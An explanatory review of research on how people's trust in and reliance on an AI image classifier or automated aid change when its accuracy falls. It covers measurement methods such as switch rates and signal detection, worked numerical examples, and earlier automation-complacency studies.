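# How People's Trust and Reliance Change When an AI Classifier Becomes Less Accurate

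## What does it mean for trust and reliance to follow a classifier's accuracy?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a picture. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including breast-cancer detection, police forensics and PlantNet, an app that names plants from photographs. Classifiers make mistakes, so in many of these settings a person decides whether to keep each label. The quality of the final answers then depends on both the program and how well the person tells its correct labels from its wrong ones. Psychologists and engineers study that judgment in research on trust in automation, where earlier experiments dealt mostly with aircraft, process plants and military equipment.

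Take one session. A person sits at a screen and sees sixty pictures, one at a time, each with a label from the classifier. She accepts the label or rejects it and moves on. The classifier gets 27 of the first thirty labels right and 18 of the next thirty, and nobody tells her that anything has changed. (The session follows, in outline, an experiment that Ingram (2023) reports in *Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems*.)

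A trial is one picture and the decision on it. Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct over a run of trials, and accuracy is the everyday word for the same quantity. In this session it is 90% over the first thirty trials, 60% over the next thirty and 75% over all sixty, so a reliability figure means little unless we know which run it covers. A block is a run of consecutive trials that the experimenter treats as a unit. The second thirty pictures form a low-reliability block, where "low" means only that the classifier is right less often than in the rest of the session.

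Trust is the person's attitude to the classifier, and reliance is what she does with its labels. The session contains 45 right labels and 15 wrong ones. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The older terms in automation research are misuse and disuse. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) also applies them to single pieces of advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, uses them more broadly. Its example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Its example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers altogether.

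Over-reliance in the narrow sense is easier to count, but it depends on how the decision turned out. If a picture is too blurred to read and the classifier has been right nine times in ten, accepting its label is sensible, yet about one time in ten it will count as over-reliance. Even a reasonable person will therefore show some over-reliance by this measure.

### Why trust and reliance can part

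Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. If a person can see at a glance that a picture shows a bicycle, she isn't uncertain and doesn't need to trust the classifier. If a wrong label has no consequences for her, she isn't vulnerable to the classifier's errors, so experimenters often give participants a small stake. Gegoff and colleagues offered participants up to 18 Australian dollars for good performance. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, paid a bonus of two Canadian dollars to anyone who got more than 70% of trials right.

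Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other writers they discuss treat it as a willingness to act or as the act itself. They object that this would confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload. They borrow a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at each step. For example, someone using a classifier might believe that several recent labels were wrong. Her attitude is wariness, her intention is to check every label from now on, and her behaviour is what she does when the next picture appears.

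People's confidence in their own answers is the most important influence on whether their trust in a classifier determines their reliance on it. Suppose someone distrusts the classifier by the fiftieth picture, and the fifty-first is too dark for her to make out. She may still accept the label because it is more likely to be right than her own guess. Her choice depends on how accurate the classifier is compared with her, not on how accurate it is in absolute terms. Similarly, a person who thinks highly of the classifier may reject a label because she recognises the animal in the picture. Lee and See describe this balance between trust and self-confidence as a main influence on reliance. Holland and colleagues call this the traditional view and cite newer work that questions whether the two trade off so simply.

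Practical obstacles also affect reliance. An operator may intend to use a system but lack the time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In a label-checking task, accepting the classifier's label is probably easier than checking it, since accepting takes one click and checking takes a careful look. A tired or hurried person could therefore keep accepting labels well after her opinion of the classifier has dropped.

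Whether people adjusted when accuracy fell is therefore two questions, because either their trust ratings or their acceptance of the classifier's labels can fall while the other stays the same. A study that measures only one can't answer both. Inconsistent terms make this distinction harder to see. Researchers also call reliance "compliance" or "dependence", and they don't always mean the same thing by these words. Ingram and colleagues use "compliance" for accepting or rejecting a classifier's labels. In research on alarms, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on while it is silent. Holland and colleagues use "dependence" for changing one's first answer to match the system's.

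Trust also has sources outside the session. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also titled *Trust in Automation*, divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with factors such as mood, workload and task difficulty. Learned trust comes from what the person knew about the system beforehand and what they see of it in use. A fall in accuracy during a session most directly affects the part of learned trust that forms in use, though a run of hard pictures could also shift situational trust.

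### Calibration to the session and to the single decision

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. This definition of calibration doesn't specify over what period trust and capabilities should match.

Suppose the person believes throughout the sixty pictures that the classifier is right three times in four. Her estimate matches the classifier's average accuracy over the session, but it is too low in the first block and too high in the second. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call high temporal specificity, which means that it doesn't reflect moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes. Resolution is a separate property that describes how much trust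 changes when the system's capability changes. If reliability falls from 90% to 60% and her estimate falls only from 90% to 85%, her trust has moved in the right direction but with poor resolution.

In these examples, people estimate how often the classifier is right, so their trust can be compared directly with its accuracy. Most studies use a less precise measure, such as how strongly people agree that they can trust the system. A score of 75 out of 100 on that measure doesn't mean that the person thinks the system is right 75% of the time, so it is safer to test whether such ratings change when accuracy changes.

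A person whose overall trust perfectly matches the classifier's accuracy in the low-reliability block still has to accept the 18 right labels and reject the 12 wrong ones, and knowing the accuracy rate does not tell her which is which. The table shows three ways of handling that block, with numbers invented for illustration. A sound decision means accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one.

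| What the person does | Right labels accepted (of 18) | Wrong labels accepted (of 12) | Labels accepted (of 30) | Sound decisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of labels without regard to the picture | 11 | 7 | 18 | 16 |
| Accepts every label | 18 | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Judges each picture | 17 | 1 | 18 | 28 |

The person who blindly accepts 60% of labels has matched her reliance to the classifier's reliability, but this doesn't help her. She over-relies seven times and under-relies seven times, and does slightly worse than someone who accepts every label. The person who judges each picture accepts the same number of labels but makes only two mistakes. These two people would look the same in a study that reported only how many labels people accepted.

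A person can also make good individual decisions while misjudging the classifier's accuracy over the session. Suppose the person who judges each picture has sharp eyes and little interest in the classifier. She rejects nearly all the wrong labels because she can see the errors herself. Asked afterwards how often the classifier was right in the second half, she says "about nine times in ten", an early impression she never revised. Her trust is far too high, although her decisions are excellent. The mistaken belief does no harm while the pictures are readable, but it harms her decisions when they aren't, because she then has to rely mostly on the classifier's record.

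According to Gegoff and colleagues, a good decision would draw on both the system's past reliability and the information it presents on the current trial. That is the argument for showing people how a system reached its advice, or how likely a given output is to be right. This information, called a transparency cue, might help with the current decision even if it doesn't change the person's general opinion of the system.

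### What makes accuracy fall

A classifier can become less accurate even if its code hasn't changed, because its accuracy depends on the images it receives. The most obvious cause is poor image quality, which Ingram and colleagues imitated by cropping and blurring the images on half of the 160 trials in their experiment. Accuracy can also fall when a run of images differs from the training data, the labelled examples from which the classifier learned. A classifier trained on daylight photographs may do badly on photographs taken after dark, and one trained on images from one hospital's scanner may do badly on images from another's. Changes to the system itself can also reduce accuracy. Lee and See distinguish chronic failures, which are permanent declines such as those caused by a software bug, from acute failures, after which the system returns to its earlier capability, as when someone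 repairs a maintenance fault.

The cause of a drop in accuracy matters because it may also affect the person using the classifier. Blur makes a picture harder for both the person and the classifier. The person's confidence in their own answer falls along with the classifier's accuracy, so they could reasonably trust the labels less while accepting as many as before. A picture that is unlike the training data may still be easy for a person, and a wrong label on it will look absurd. Two drops in accuracy from 90% to 60% can therefore call for different behaviour, and this matters for experiments that produce the drop by scheduling more wrong answers.

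### Which experiments can show a response to a drop

Studies most often vary accuracy between groups. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people each completed 120 simulated missions in which they chose between two uninhabited vehicles with help from an automated adviser called the Recommender. The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for the others. Comparing the groups shows how a given level of reliability affects trust and reliance, but not how people respond to a drop, because no participant experienced one. Someone whose system falls from 90% to 65% can compare it with a better past, unlike someone who has only known 65%, and may overreact to the contrast or continue for a while as if nothing had happened.

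To see how people respond to a change in accuracy, the experimenter has to change it for the same person during the session. Holland and colleagues did this with a task in which people judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, when the colors were split 51 to 49. After the person answered, an automated aid gave its recommendation, and the person could keep or change the answer. Over six blocks of fifty trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Only the first group can show a response to a drop, but the second provides a partial check. People get practised, tired or bored over 300 trials, and if ratings fell in both groups, that would suggest a cause other than falling accuracy. A third group with constant accuracy would make a clearer comparison.

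The terms papers use for their designs don't reliably show whether accuracy changed during a participant's session. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same schedule and call their experiment "between-subjects" because they assigned people to either the rising or the falling order, but accuracy changed for every participant. Ingram and colleagues call their design "within-subjects", and each person saw both correct and incorrect labels. This allows a comparison of reactions to correct and incorrect outputs, but seeing both is not the same as seeing incorrect outputs become more frequent during a session.

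A classifier's accuracy can drop suddenly, decline gradually, or alternate between high and low. When it drops suddenly, as from 27 correct labels in 30 to 18, researchers can compare the trials just before and just after the change. A gradual decline has no single point at which a response should begin. An alternating schedule lets researchers test whether trust recovers when accuracy does. Studying any of these patterns requires measuring trust repeatedly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of pill-recognition software, criticises the common practice of taking one "snapshot" of trust at the end of an experiment, which misses how trust changes from one interaction to the next. Holland and colleagues asked for a trust rating every ten trials.

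Experiments also differ in the feedback participants get after each decision. Gegoff and colleagues told people after every mission whether the advice had been correct. Holland and colleagues gave no feedback in 2024, and Holland and Neyedli added it after every trial in 2025. Without feedback, a person can detect a drop in accuracy mainly by noticing that she disagrees with the system more often, and how well that works depends on her own skill. Suppose there are two possible answers, she is right with probability *p*, the system is right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* of trials. If she is right 95% of the time, a fall in the system's reliability from 90% to 60% raises disagreement from 14% of trials to 41%. If she is right only 60% of the time, the same fall raises disagreement from 42% to 48%, which is fewer than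 two extra pictures in thirty. So in a difficult task without feedback, a flat trust rating may mean that she did not react to the drop, or that she had almost no way of seeing it.

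## How can an experiment tell whether users have adjusted?

When a system becomes less accurate, some common measures of reliance change even if the user still treats its advice exactly as before, while others stay the same even though the user should have treated it differently. Before we interpret a fall in one of these measures as a reaction to the drop in accuracy, we need to know how much it would have fallen if the user hadn't reacted.

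### What researchers count

In the usual procedure, a person answers, sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure. With two answers per trial and an occasional rating, researchers can calculate the following for each block.

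| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Trust rating | Sum of the ratings ÷ number of ratings |
| Agreement rate | Trials on which the final answer equals the system's ÷ all trials |
| Switch rate | Initial disagreements after which the person adopts the system's answer ÷ all initial disagreements |
| Acceptance of right advice | Right answers adopted after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements on which the system is right |
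| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong answers adopted after an initial disagreement ÷ initial disagreements on which the system is wrong |
| Final accuracy | Trials on which the final answer is right ÷ all trials |

The agreement rate includes trials on which the person had already chosen the system's answer, so the advice may not have influenced them. The switch rate leaves those trials out. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats it as the stricter measure because switching takes a deliberate act. Neither rate shows whether following the advice was a good idea, so the table also has separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Many papers call the acceptance rate for right advice "relative AI reliance". For wrong advice, they instead report "relative self-reliance", the share that the person resists. *How Performance Pressure Influences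 AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives both definitions, which come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023).

An experiment should compare the accuracy of users' final answers with that of users alone and the system alone. All three should be measured in the same block of trials, because blurred pictures can make both users and the system less accurate.

### A drop from 90% to 60%

In a task with two possible answers, a person working alone might be right 70% of the time. Her errors are independent of the system's, so the system is just as likely to fail on pictures she gets right as on pictures she gets wrong. When the two disagree, she chooses between their answers by coin toss. The table shows the results of 100 trials at each level of system reliability. At 90%, for example, both are right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of trials.

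| Initial answers in 100 trials | System right 90% of the time | System right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Person wrong, system right | 27 | 18 |
| Person right, system wrong | 7 | 28 |

With only two answers to choose from, the user and the classifier agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. At 90% reliability, they initially agree on 66 of 100 trials and disagree on 34. She switches to the classifier's answer on 17 of the 34, so the final agreement rate is 83%. At 60% reliability, they initially agree on 54 trials and disagree on 46. She switches on 23 of the 46, so the final agreement rate is 77%. The agreement rate falls by six points even though her policy is the same. The switch rate is 50% in both blocks, which correctly shows no change.

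Her final accuracy is 63 + 13.5 + 3.5 = 80% in the first block and 42 + 9 + 14 = 65% in the second. She would have scored 70% in the second block by ignoring the system.

Over-reliance is harder to interpret because papers divide by different totals. She ends up with the system's wrong answer on 6.5 trials in the first block and 26 in the second, which is 65% of all wrong advice both times. However, on 12 of those 26 trials she had given the same wrong answer before she saw any advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only initial disagreements, which gives 50% in both blocks. Raees and Papangelis print a formula that divides the right answers she abandoned by all initial disagreements, whether the system was right or wrong. By that formula, her over-reliance rises from 10% to 30%, and the change in the system accounts for all of the increase.

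### The best fixed policy

Keep *p* for the person's accuracy and *r* for the system's, and let *s* be the share of disagreements on which she switches, without regard to the picture. Then

final accuracy = *pr* + *s*(1 − *p*)*r* + (1 − *s*)*p*(1 − *r*) = *p* + *s*(*r* − *p*).

Switching more often raises her accuracy when the system is more accurate than she is and lowers it when the system is less accurate. At 90% reliability her accuracy is 70 + 20*s* per cent, so she does best by always switching, which gives her 90%. At 60% reliability it is 70 − 10*s* per cent, so she does best by never switching, which gives her 70%. If she switches half the time, she scores ten percentage points below her best possible score in the first block and five below it in the second.

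The formula also shows that users don't always need to change their behavior when reliability drops. If reliability fell from 90% to 75%, the system would still be more accurate than she is, and she should keep switching every time. A flat switch rate is therefore a failure to adjust only if the system has become less accurate than the person. If both are 70% accurate, someone who always switches and someone who never does will both score 70%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that report only accuracy and agreement, because these figures can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

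People who can't tell good advice from bad can do no better than this all-or-nothing rule. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss, both measured against a rational decision-maker facing the same task. One comes from following advice too much or too little, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. In the coin-tossing example, the person has nothing to go on except the two answers, so her whole loss comes from following the advice too much or too little.

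### When the person can spot some errors

Usually the picture offers some further evidence. A second look may show that the system's answer is absurd, or that her own was careless. She will then accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general formula. If *h* is the acceptance rate for right advice and *f* the rate for wrong advice,

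final accuracy = *pr* + *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*rh*.

Suppose she accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice in both blocks. Her final accuracy is then 90% in the first block and 79% in the second. The 79% is higher than both her own 70% and the system's 60%, which she could not achieve by accepting right and wrong advice at the same rate. The highest accuracy she could reach is the share of trials on which her first answer or the system's advice is right, 97% in the first block and 88% in the second.

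But her switch rate now falls too, from 23 of 34 disagreements (68%) in the first block to 20 of 46 (43%) in the second. It falls because she meets more wrong advice, which she rejects at the same rate as before, not because she has become more suspicious. Holland and colleagues calculated one switch rate for each block regardless of whether the advice was right, so a switch rate that followed reliability in their experiment doesn't by itself show that people had changed how they judged the advice. To test that, researchers have to calculate *h* and *f* separately before and after the drop.

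### Signal detection theory

Imagine someone listening for a faint tone in a noisy room. She says "yes" on 90% of the trials that contain a tone. She may have excellent hearing, or she may say "yes" on nearly every trial. To find out which, we have to check how often she says "yes" when there is no tone. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well she hears the tone and how readily she says "yes".

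Berger and colleagues apply this to advice. Each trial is an initial disagreement, right advice corresponds to the tone, and accepting advice corresponds to saying "yes". Accepting right advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is *h* and the false-alarm rate is *f*.

The theory assumes that on each disagreement the person forms an impression of how plausible the system's answer is. Right answers look more plausible on average, but some wrong ones look good and some right ones look odd. If we plot the impressions, we get two overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be equally wide. The person accepts any answer whose plausibility exceeds a certain cutoff. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias,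 written *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative *c* means that she readily accepts advice, and a positive *c* means that she tends to reject it. The formulas are

*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*) and *c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% converts to 0, 84% to 1 and 16% to −1.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
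|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After it, if she becomes more cautious | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| After it, if she gets better at spotting errors | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, she accepts much less wrong advice than before, but she also rejects more right advice. She has only raised her cutoff for accepting advice and is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Some simpler measures don't distinguish a higher cutoff from better sensitivity. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. That ratio would rise from 1.7 to 3.1 between the first two rows, although her sensitivity is the same.

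Raising the cutoff for accepting advice can still be the right response to a drop in accuracy. In the worked example, right advice outnumbers wrong advice by 27 to 7 among the disagreements in the good block, so the user should accept even answers that look a little doubtful. In the low-reliability block, wrong advice outnumbers right advice by 28 to 18, so she should be more selective. A user who accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of about 1.7. With that sensitivity and the best cutoff for each block, she would accept 95% of right and 48% of wrong advice in the good block, then 72% and 13% in the low-reliability block. If she kept the first cutoff after the drop, she would score about 74% instead of 79%. A person with no sensitivity who kept switching to the AI's answer every time would score 60% instead of 70%, so failing to adjust lowers the score less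 for someone who can spot errors.

Real users may have very little sensitivity. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meal planning for diabetes and recorded their answers before and after an AI suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 initially right answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 initially wrong answers (42%). If we count each of these changes as accepting the advice, *d′* is about −0.1, so they were no better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people also rejected more than half of the right advice they disagreed with. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time.

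Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, and found more caution and a little more sensitivity. When people disagreed with the advice, they accepted it on average 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. These figures are averages over whole experiments, so they don't show how people respond to a drop in accuracy.

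Measuring a change in *d′* or *c* within a session takes many trials. In the worked example, a good block of thirty trials contains only about two disagreements in which the system is wrong, so one click could move *f* from 0% to 50%. If the system is perfect in the first block, as it was for one of Holland and colleagues' groups, *f* is undefined. Researchers can use longer blocks or combine data from many people, but they can't learn much about one person from one short block.

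Papers also use *d′* to measure different things. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) report four experiments in which advice described as coming from an AI became less accurate partway through for every participant. Their *d′* measures how well people told two kinds of image apart, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones. They subtract each person's *d′* without advice from that person's *d′* with it, separately for right and wrong advice. Right advice should raise *d′* both for people who follow all the advice and for people who rely on it appropriately. Wrong advice should lower *d′* for people who follow it all and leave it about the same for those who rely on it appropriately.

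### What measuring does to the result

Asking people to answer before they see the advice lets researchers see when they switch, but it may also change how people respond. A person who has already given an answer will notice each disagreement with the system. If the advice appears together with the picture, she may never form a conflicting opinion. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that an adviser's agreement with people's own answers influenced their trust even when they got feedback after every trial. Answering first could therefore make a drop in accuracy easier to notice, but it could also make trust depend more on agreement than on accuracy.

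Holland and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind. Trust ratings stayed flat in their experiment, but they fell in an earlier one by Rittenberg and colleagues, which had a similar schedule and asked for only one answer per trial. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments weren't a controlled test of the procedure. Giving a first answer might also make people less willing to change it. Berger and colleagues found a strong tendency to keep the first answer, though their data can't show how much of that comes from having to state it.

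The alternative is to show the advice at once. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) did this in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* because they thought it closer to how doctors use such systems. Each of their 132 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers, so the classifier's accuracy differed between groups. Participants completed 16 trials without help after every 48 with it, which measured how well they performed alone throughout the session. This design shows whether advice improves accuracy, but not whether the advice changed a particular answer.

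Peters and Scharlau tried to get both by having people classify the same images without advice one to ten days earlier. But people also change their minds for reasons other than advice. In an extreme case, someone ignores the advice completely, is right 70% of the time in each session, and makes unrelated errors in the two sessions. She will still appear to accept 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, because her second answer is right 70% of the time. That would give her a *d′* of about 1 even though she never used the advice. People's errors are surely more consistent than that, but some of the switches measured across sessions will be unrelated to the advice.

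Trust ratings have a similar timing problem. A rating after every trial would locate a change most precisely, but it interrupts the task and keeps reminding people to judge the system, which may make them notice a drop they would otherwise have missed. Less frequent ratings interfere less but locate the change less precisely. Peters and Scharlau asked for ratings after every second block of 24 trials and again at the end. The first rating after accuracy began to fall therefore followed one good block and one worse one, and participants could reasonably have based their rating on either.

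Frequent ratings also have to be short. Holland and colleagues asked for 31 ratings, each given with a slider on one statement, "I can trust the automated detection system". *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) averages 19 questionnaire items into one trust score, and giving that questionnaire 31 times would mean 589 questions. But a single item has no other items to balance out a careless answer or an odd reading of the word "trust". It also can't show whether people have come to doubt the system's competence, its consistency or something else. Single items are probably good enough to detect a large change in the same person, but a small or missing change is hard to interpret.

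Peters and Scharlau also asked separately how much people distrusted the advice. They define trust as willingness to rely and distrust as hesitance to rely, which involves wariness and vigilance, and they argue that a person can have a lot of both. Someone might, for example, use most of the system's labels and still check each one. On a single trust scale, that person could choose the same middling score as someone who has no strong opinion and checks nothing. This is a reasonable argument for two scales, but their data don't settle it, because trust and distrust ratings were strongly negatively correlated. They acknowledge that some participants may have treated the distrust question as the trust question in reverse.

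## What did earlier studies of automation find when reliability changed?

Much of the early evidence on changing reliability comes from simulated factories and cockpits. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant, which they could leave to automatic controllers or operate by hand. Trust fell gradually when faults occurred and recovered gradually afterwards. Lee and Moray used a regression to find out what had changed people's trust, then fitted a "trust transfer function", a formula for how an event's effect spreads over later ratings. Trust depended on how well operator and plant were performing together, whether there was a fault, and how much the operator had trusted the plant before.

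A much simpler formula of the same kind, with invented weights, shows why earlier trust matters:

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × the trust that the latest run would justify by itself.

Suppose a good run justifies a trust of 80 and a faulty run justifies 30. An operator who starts at 80 drops to 60 after one faulty run, then climbs to 68, 73 and 76 over three good ones. She is still four points below where she started, even though the formula gives good and faulty runs the same weight. A researcher who stopped measuring there might conclude that the fault had done lasting damage. If the fault had persisted over those three runs instead, her trust would have dropped from 60 to 48, 41 and 36, and would still be falling.

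Operators in such a plant can act on their distrust by switching to manual control. Lee and Moray proposed that this choice depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and confidence in their own manual control. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked both attitudes and the choice of control through four experiments with the plant. In 1996, Muir and Moray reported a strong positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it. They also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less saves effort, but it makes it harder to notice when the automation gets worse.

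### Complacency

Aviation researchers call it complacency when people check a steadily good system less and miss its rare errors. The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The usual explanation is that such a system gives people few reasons to check it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested a version of this idea on 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people.

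Participants worked on a simple flight simulation. They followed a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a program monitored four meters for malfunctions. When the program detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the program corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained sixteen malfunctions. The researchers warned everyone that the program was not completely reliable.

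In every block, the program caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. In the first block, the constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in how many of the program's misses they caught. After the fourth block, people with the alternating program were catching more than 80% of the misses, while people with a constant program were still catching a low percentage. The more watchful participants did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so they apparently did not catch more misses by neglecting the other tasks.

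In the last twenty minutes, the program caught no malfunctions. This was the only drop in reliability that people with a constant program experienced. They became better at catching malfunctions themselves but still did worse than people with the alternating program.

Monitoring seemed to suffer because reliability was constant, not because it was high, which doesn't quite fit the usual account of complacency. People whose program caught only 56% of malfunctions were no more watchful than people whose program caught 87.5%, although they had seven misses to find in each block instead of two. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. However, 24 people spread over four schedules are too few to rule out a real difference between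 the two constant levels.

Average reliability can't explain the alternating program's advantage either, because the program averaged about 72% over each pair of blocks, the same as the average of the two constant levels. Sanchez later noted in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that most research had looked only at the error rate and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time.

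People can detect a small share of errors and still be checking enough. Suppose a person checks half the outputs of a system that makes 40 errors in 100, and so misses 20 errors. With a system that makes 8 errors in 100, she checks a quarter of the outputs and misses six. Her detection rate has halved, but fewer errors get past her and she has more time for other work. We would have to show that more checks were worth the effort before calling her complacent. The people with the 56% program are a more convincing case of complacency, because they had a lot to gain from watching the meters, and their results on the other tasks suggest they could have watched them more closely without giving up much.

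Complacency also depended on whether other tasks competed for people's attention. When monitoring the meters was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

### Why better monitoring can go with lower trust

People who use a program that alternates between good and bad blocks learn that a good run doesn't guarantee another. This gives them reason to trust it less and to keep checking it. Muir and Moray found a negative correlation between trust and monitoring, which fits this explanation. The 1992 report shows that monitoring improved, but it contains no trust ratings. Based on other experiments, it is plausible that trust fell at the same time.

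If trust did fall, the loss may have been useful. Someone using a program that always detects 87.5% of malfunctions might catch 30% of the ones it misses. Together they would catch 14 + 0.6 = 14.6 malfunctions out of 16. Someone whose program alternates between 87.5% and 56.25% might trust it less and catch 80% of its misses. Together they would catch 14 + 1.6 = 15.6 in the good blocks and 9 + 5.6 = 14.6 in the bad ones. Their average of 15.1 is higher than the first pair's, even though the first program is steadier and more accurate. The 30% is invented, but Parasuraman and colleagues did find that people and program together performed better when reliability varied. A higher trust rating is therefore not always a better outcome, though this doesn't justify making a good system worse on purpose.

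### Robots, diagnostic aids and drinking glasses

In *Automated diagnostic aids*, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) changed the aid's reliability partway through the session. Participants responded to both the initial reliability and the later change, but their opinions of the aid did not perfectly match how they used it.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot that could act with some autonomy. The scenarios were hard enough that people had to use that autonomy, and periods of low reliability came at different points. Drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched autonomy modes, and how well they thought they had performed. In a regression that also included features of the robot and the scenario, people's trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's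 performance. People who blame their own driving for a collision may not trust the robot less because of it.

The experiment closest to a classifier's task used a simulated quality monitor for drinking glasses. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) analysed data from 21 people who each completed four blocks of thirty trials. On each trial, a red light came on only if the monitor classified a glass as faulty. Participants chose to pass or examine the glass, saw its true condition, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. The monitor was always right in the first block and averaged 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy in the other three, which came in random order.

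*Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper apparently based on the same data, describes how trust changed within each block. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest of the session became 0 and the highest became 1. Trust in the perfect monitor reached 1 after 13 trials. Trust in the 90% monitor settled at a fairly high level, and trust in the 80% monitor rose slightly from about the fifteenth trial. Only trust in the 70% monitor declined steadily, starting before the tenth trial and falling to an average of 0.33.

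The researchers told people that each block used a different monitor, so this was not quite a response to falling accuracy. Average trust began at about 0.6 for all three imperfect monitors, whichever monitor people had just used. People seem to have formed a new opinion each time, perhaps influenced by the perfect monitor they had used first. Someone who believes she is still using the same classifier has no such reason to start again, and the finding may not apply to people whose first experience is with a poor system.

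Yu and colleagues also measured how trust changed after runs of right and wrong answers. One error lowered it by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four right answers in a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Errors therefore changed trust more than right answers did, unlike in the simple formula above. Errors also lowered trust less as people gained experience with a monitor. If the same happens when a single system deteriorates, a long run of right answers beforehand could slow the loss of trust.

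These averages suggest why trust fell at 70% but not at 80%. An 80% monitor gives about four right answers for each wrong one, and four right answers in a row raise trust slightly more than one error lowers it. A 70% monitor gives just over two right answers for each wrong one, evidently too few to offset the loss. Yu and colleagues infer that people's threshold for acceptable accuracy lies between 70% and 80%. Because the study had 21 people and only three imperfect monitors, this threshold is better read as the point where gains and losses in trust happened to balance in this task. *Do I Trust a Machine?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, also describes notable differences between two groups of users, so the average curve may hide quite different reactions.

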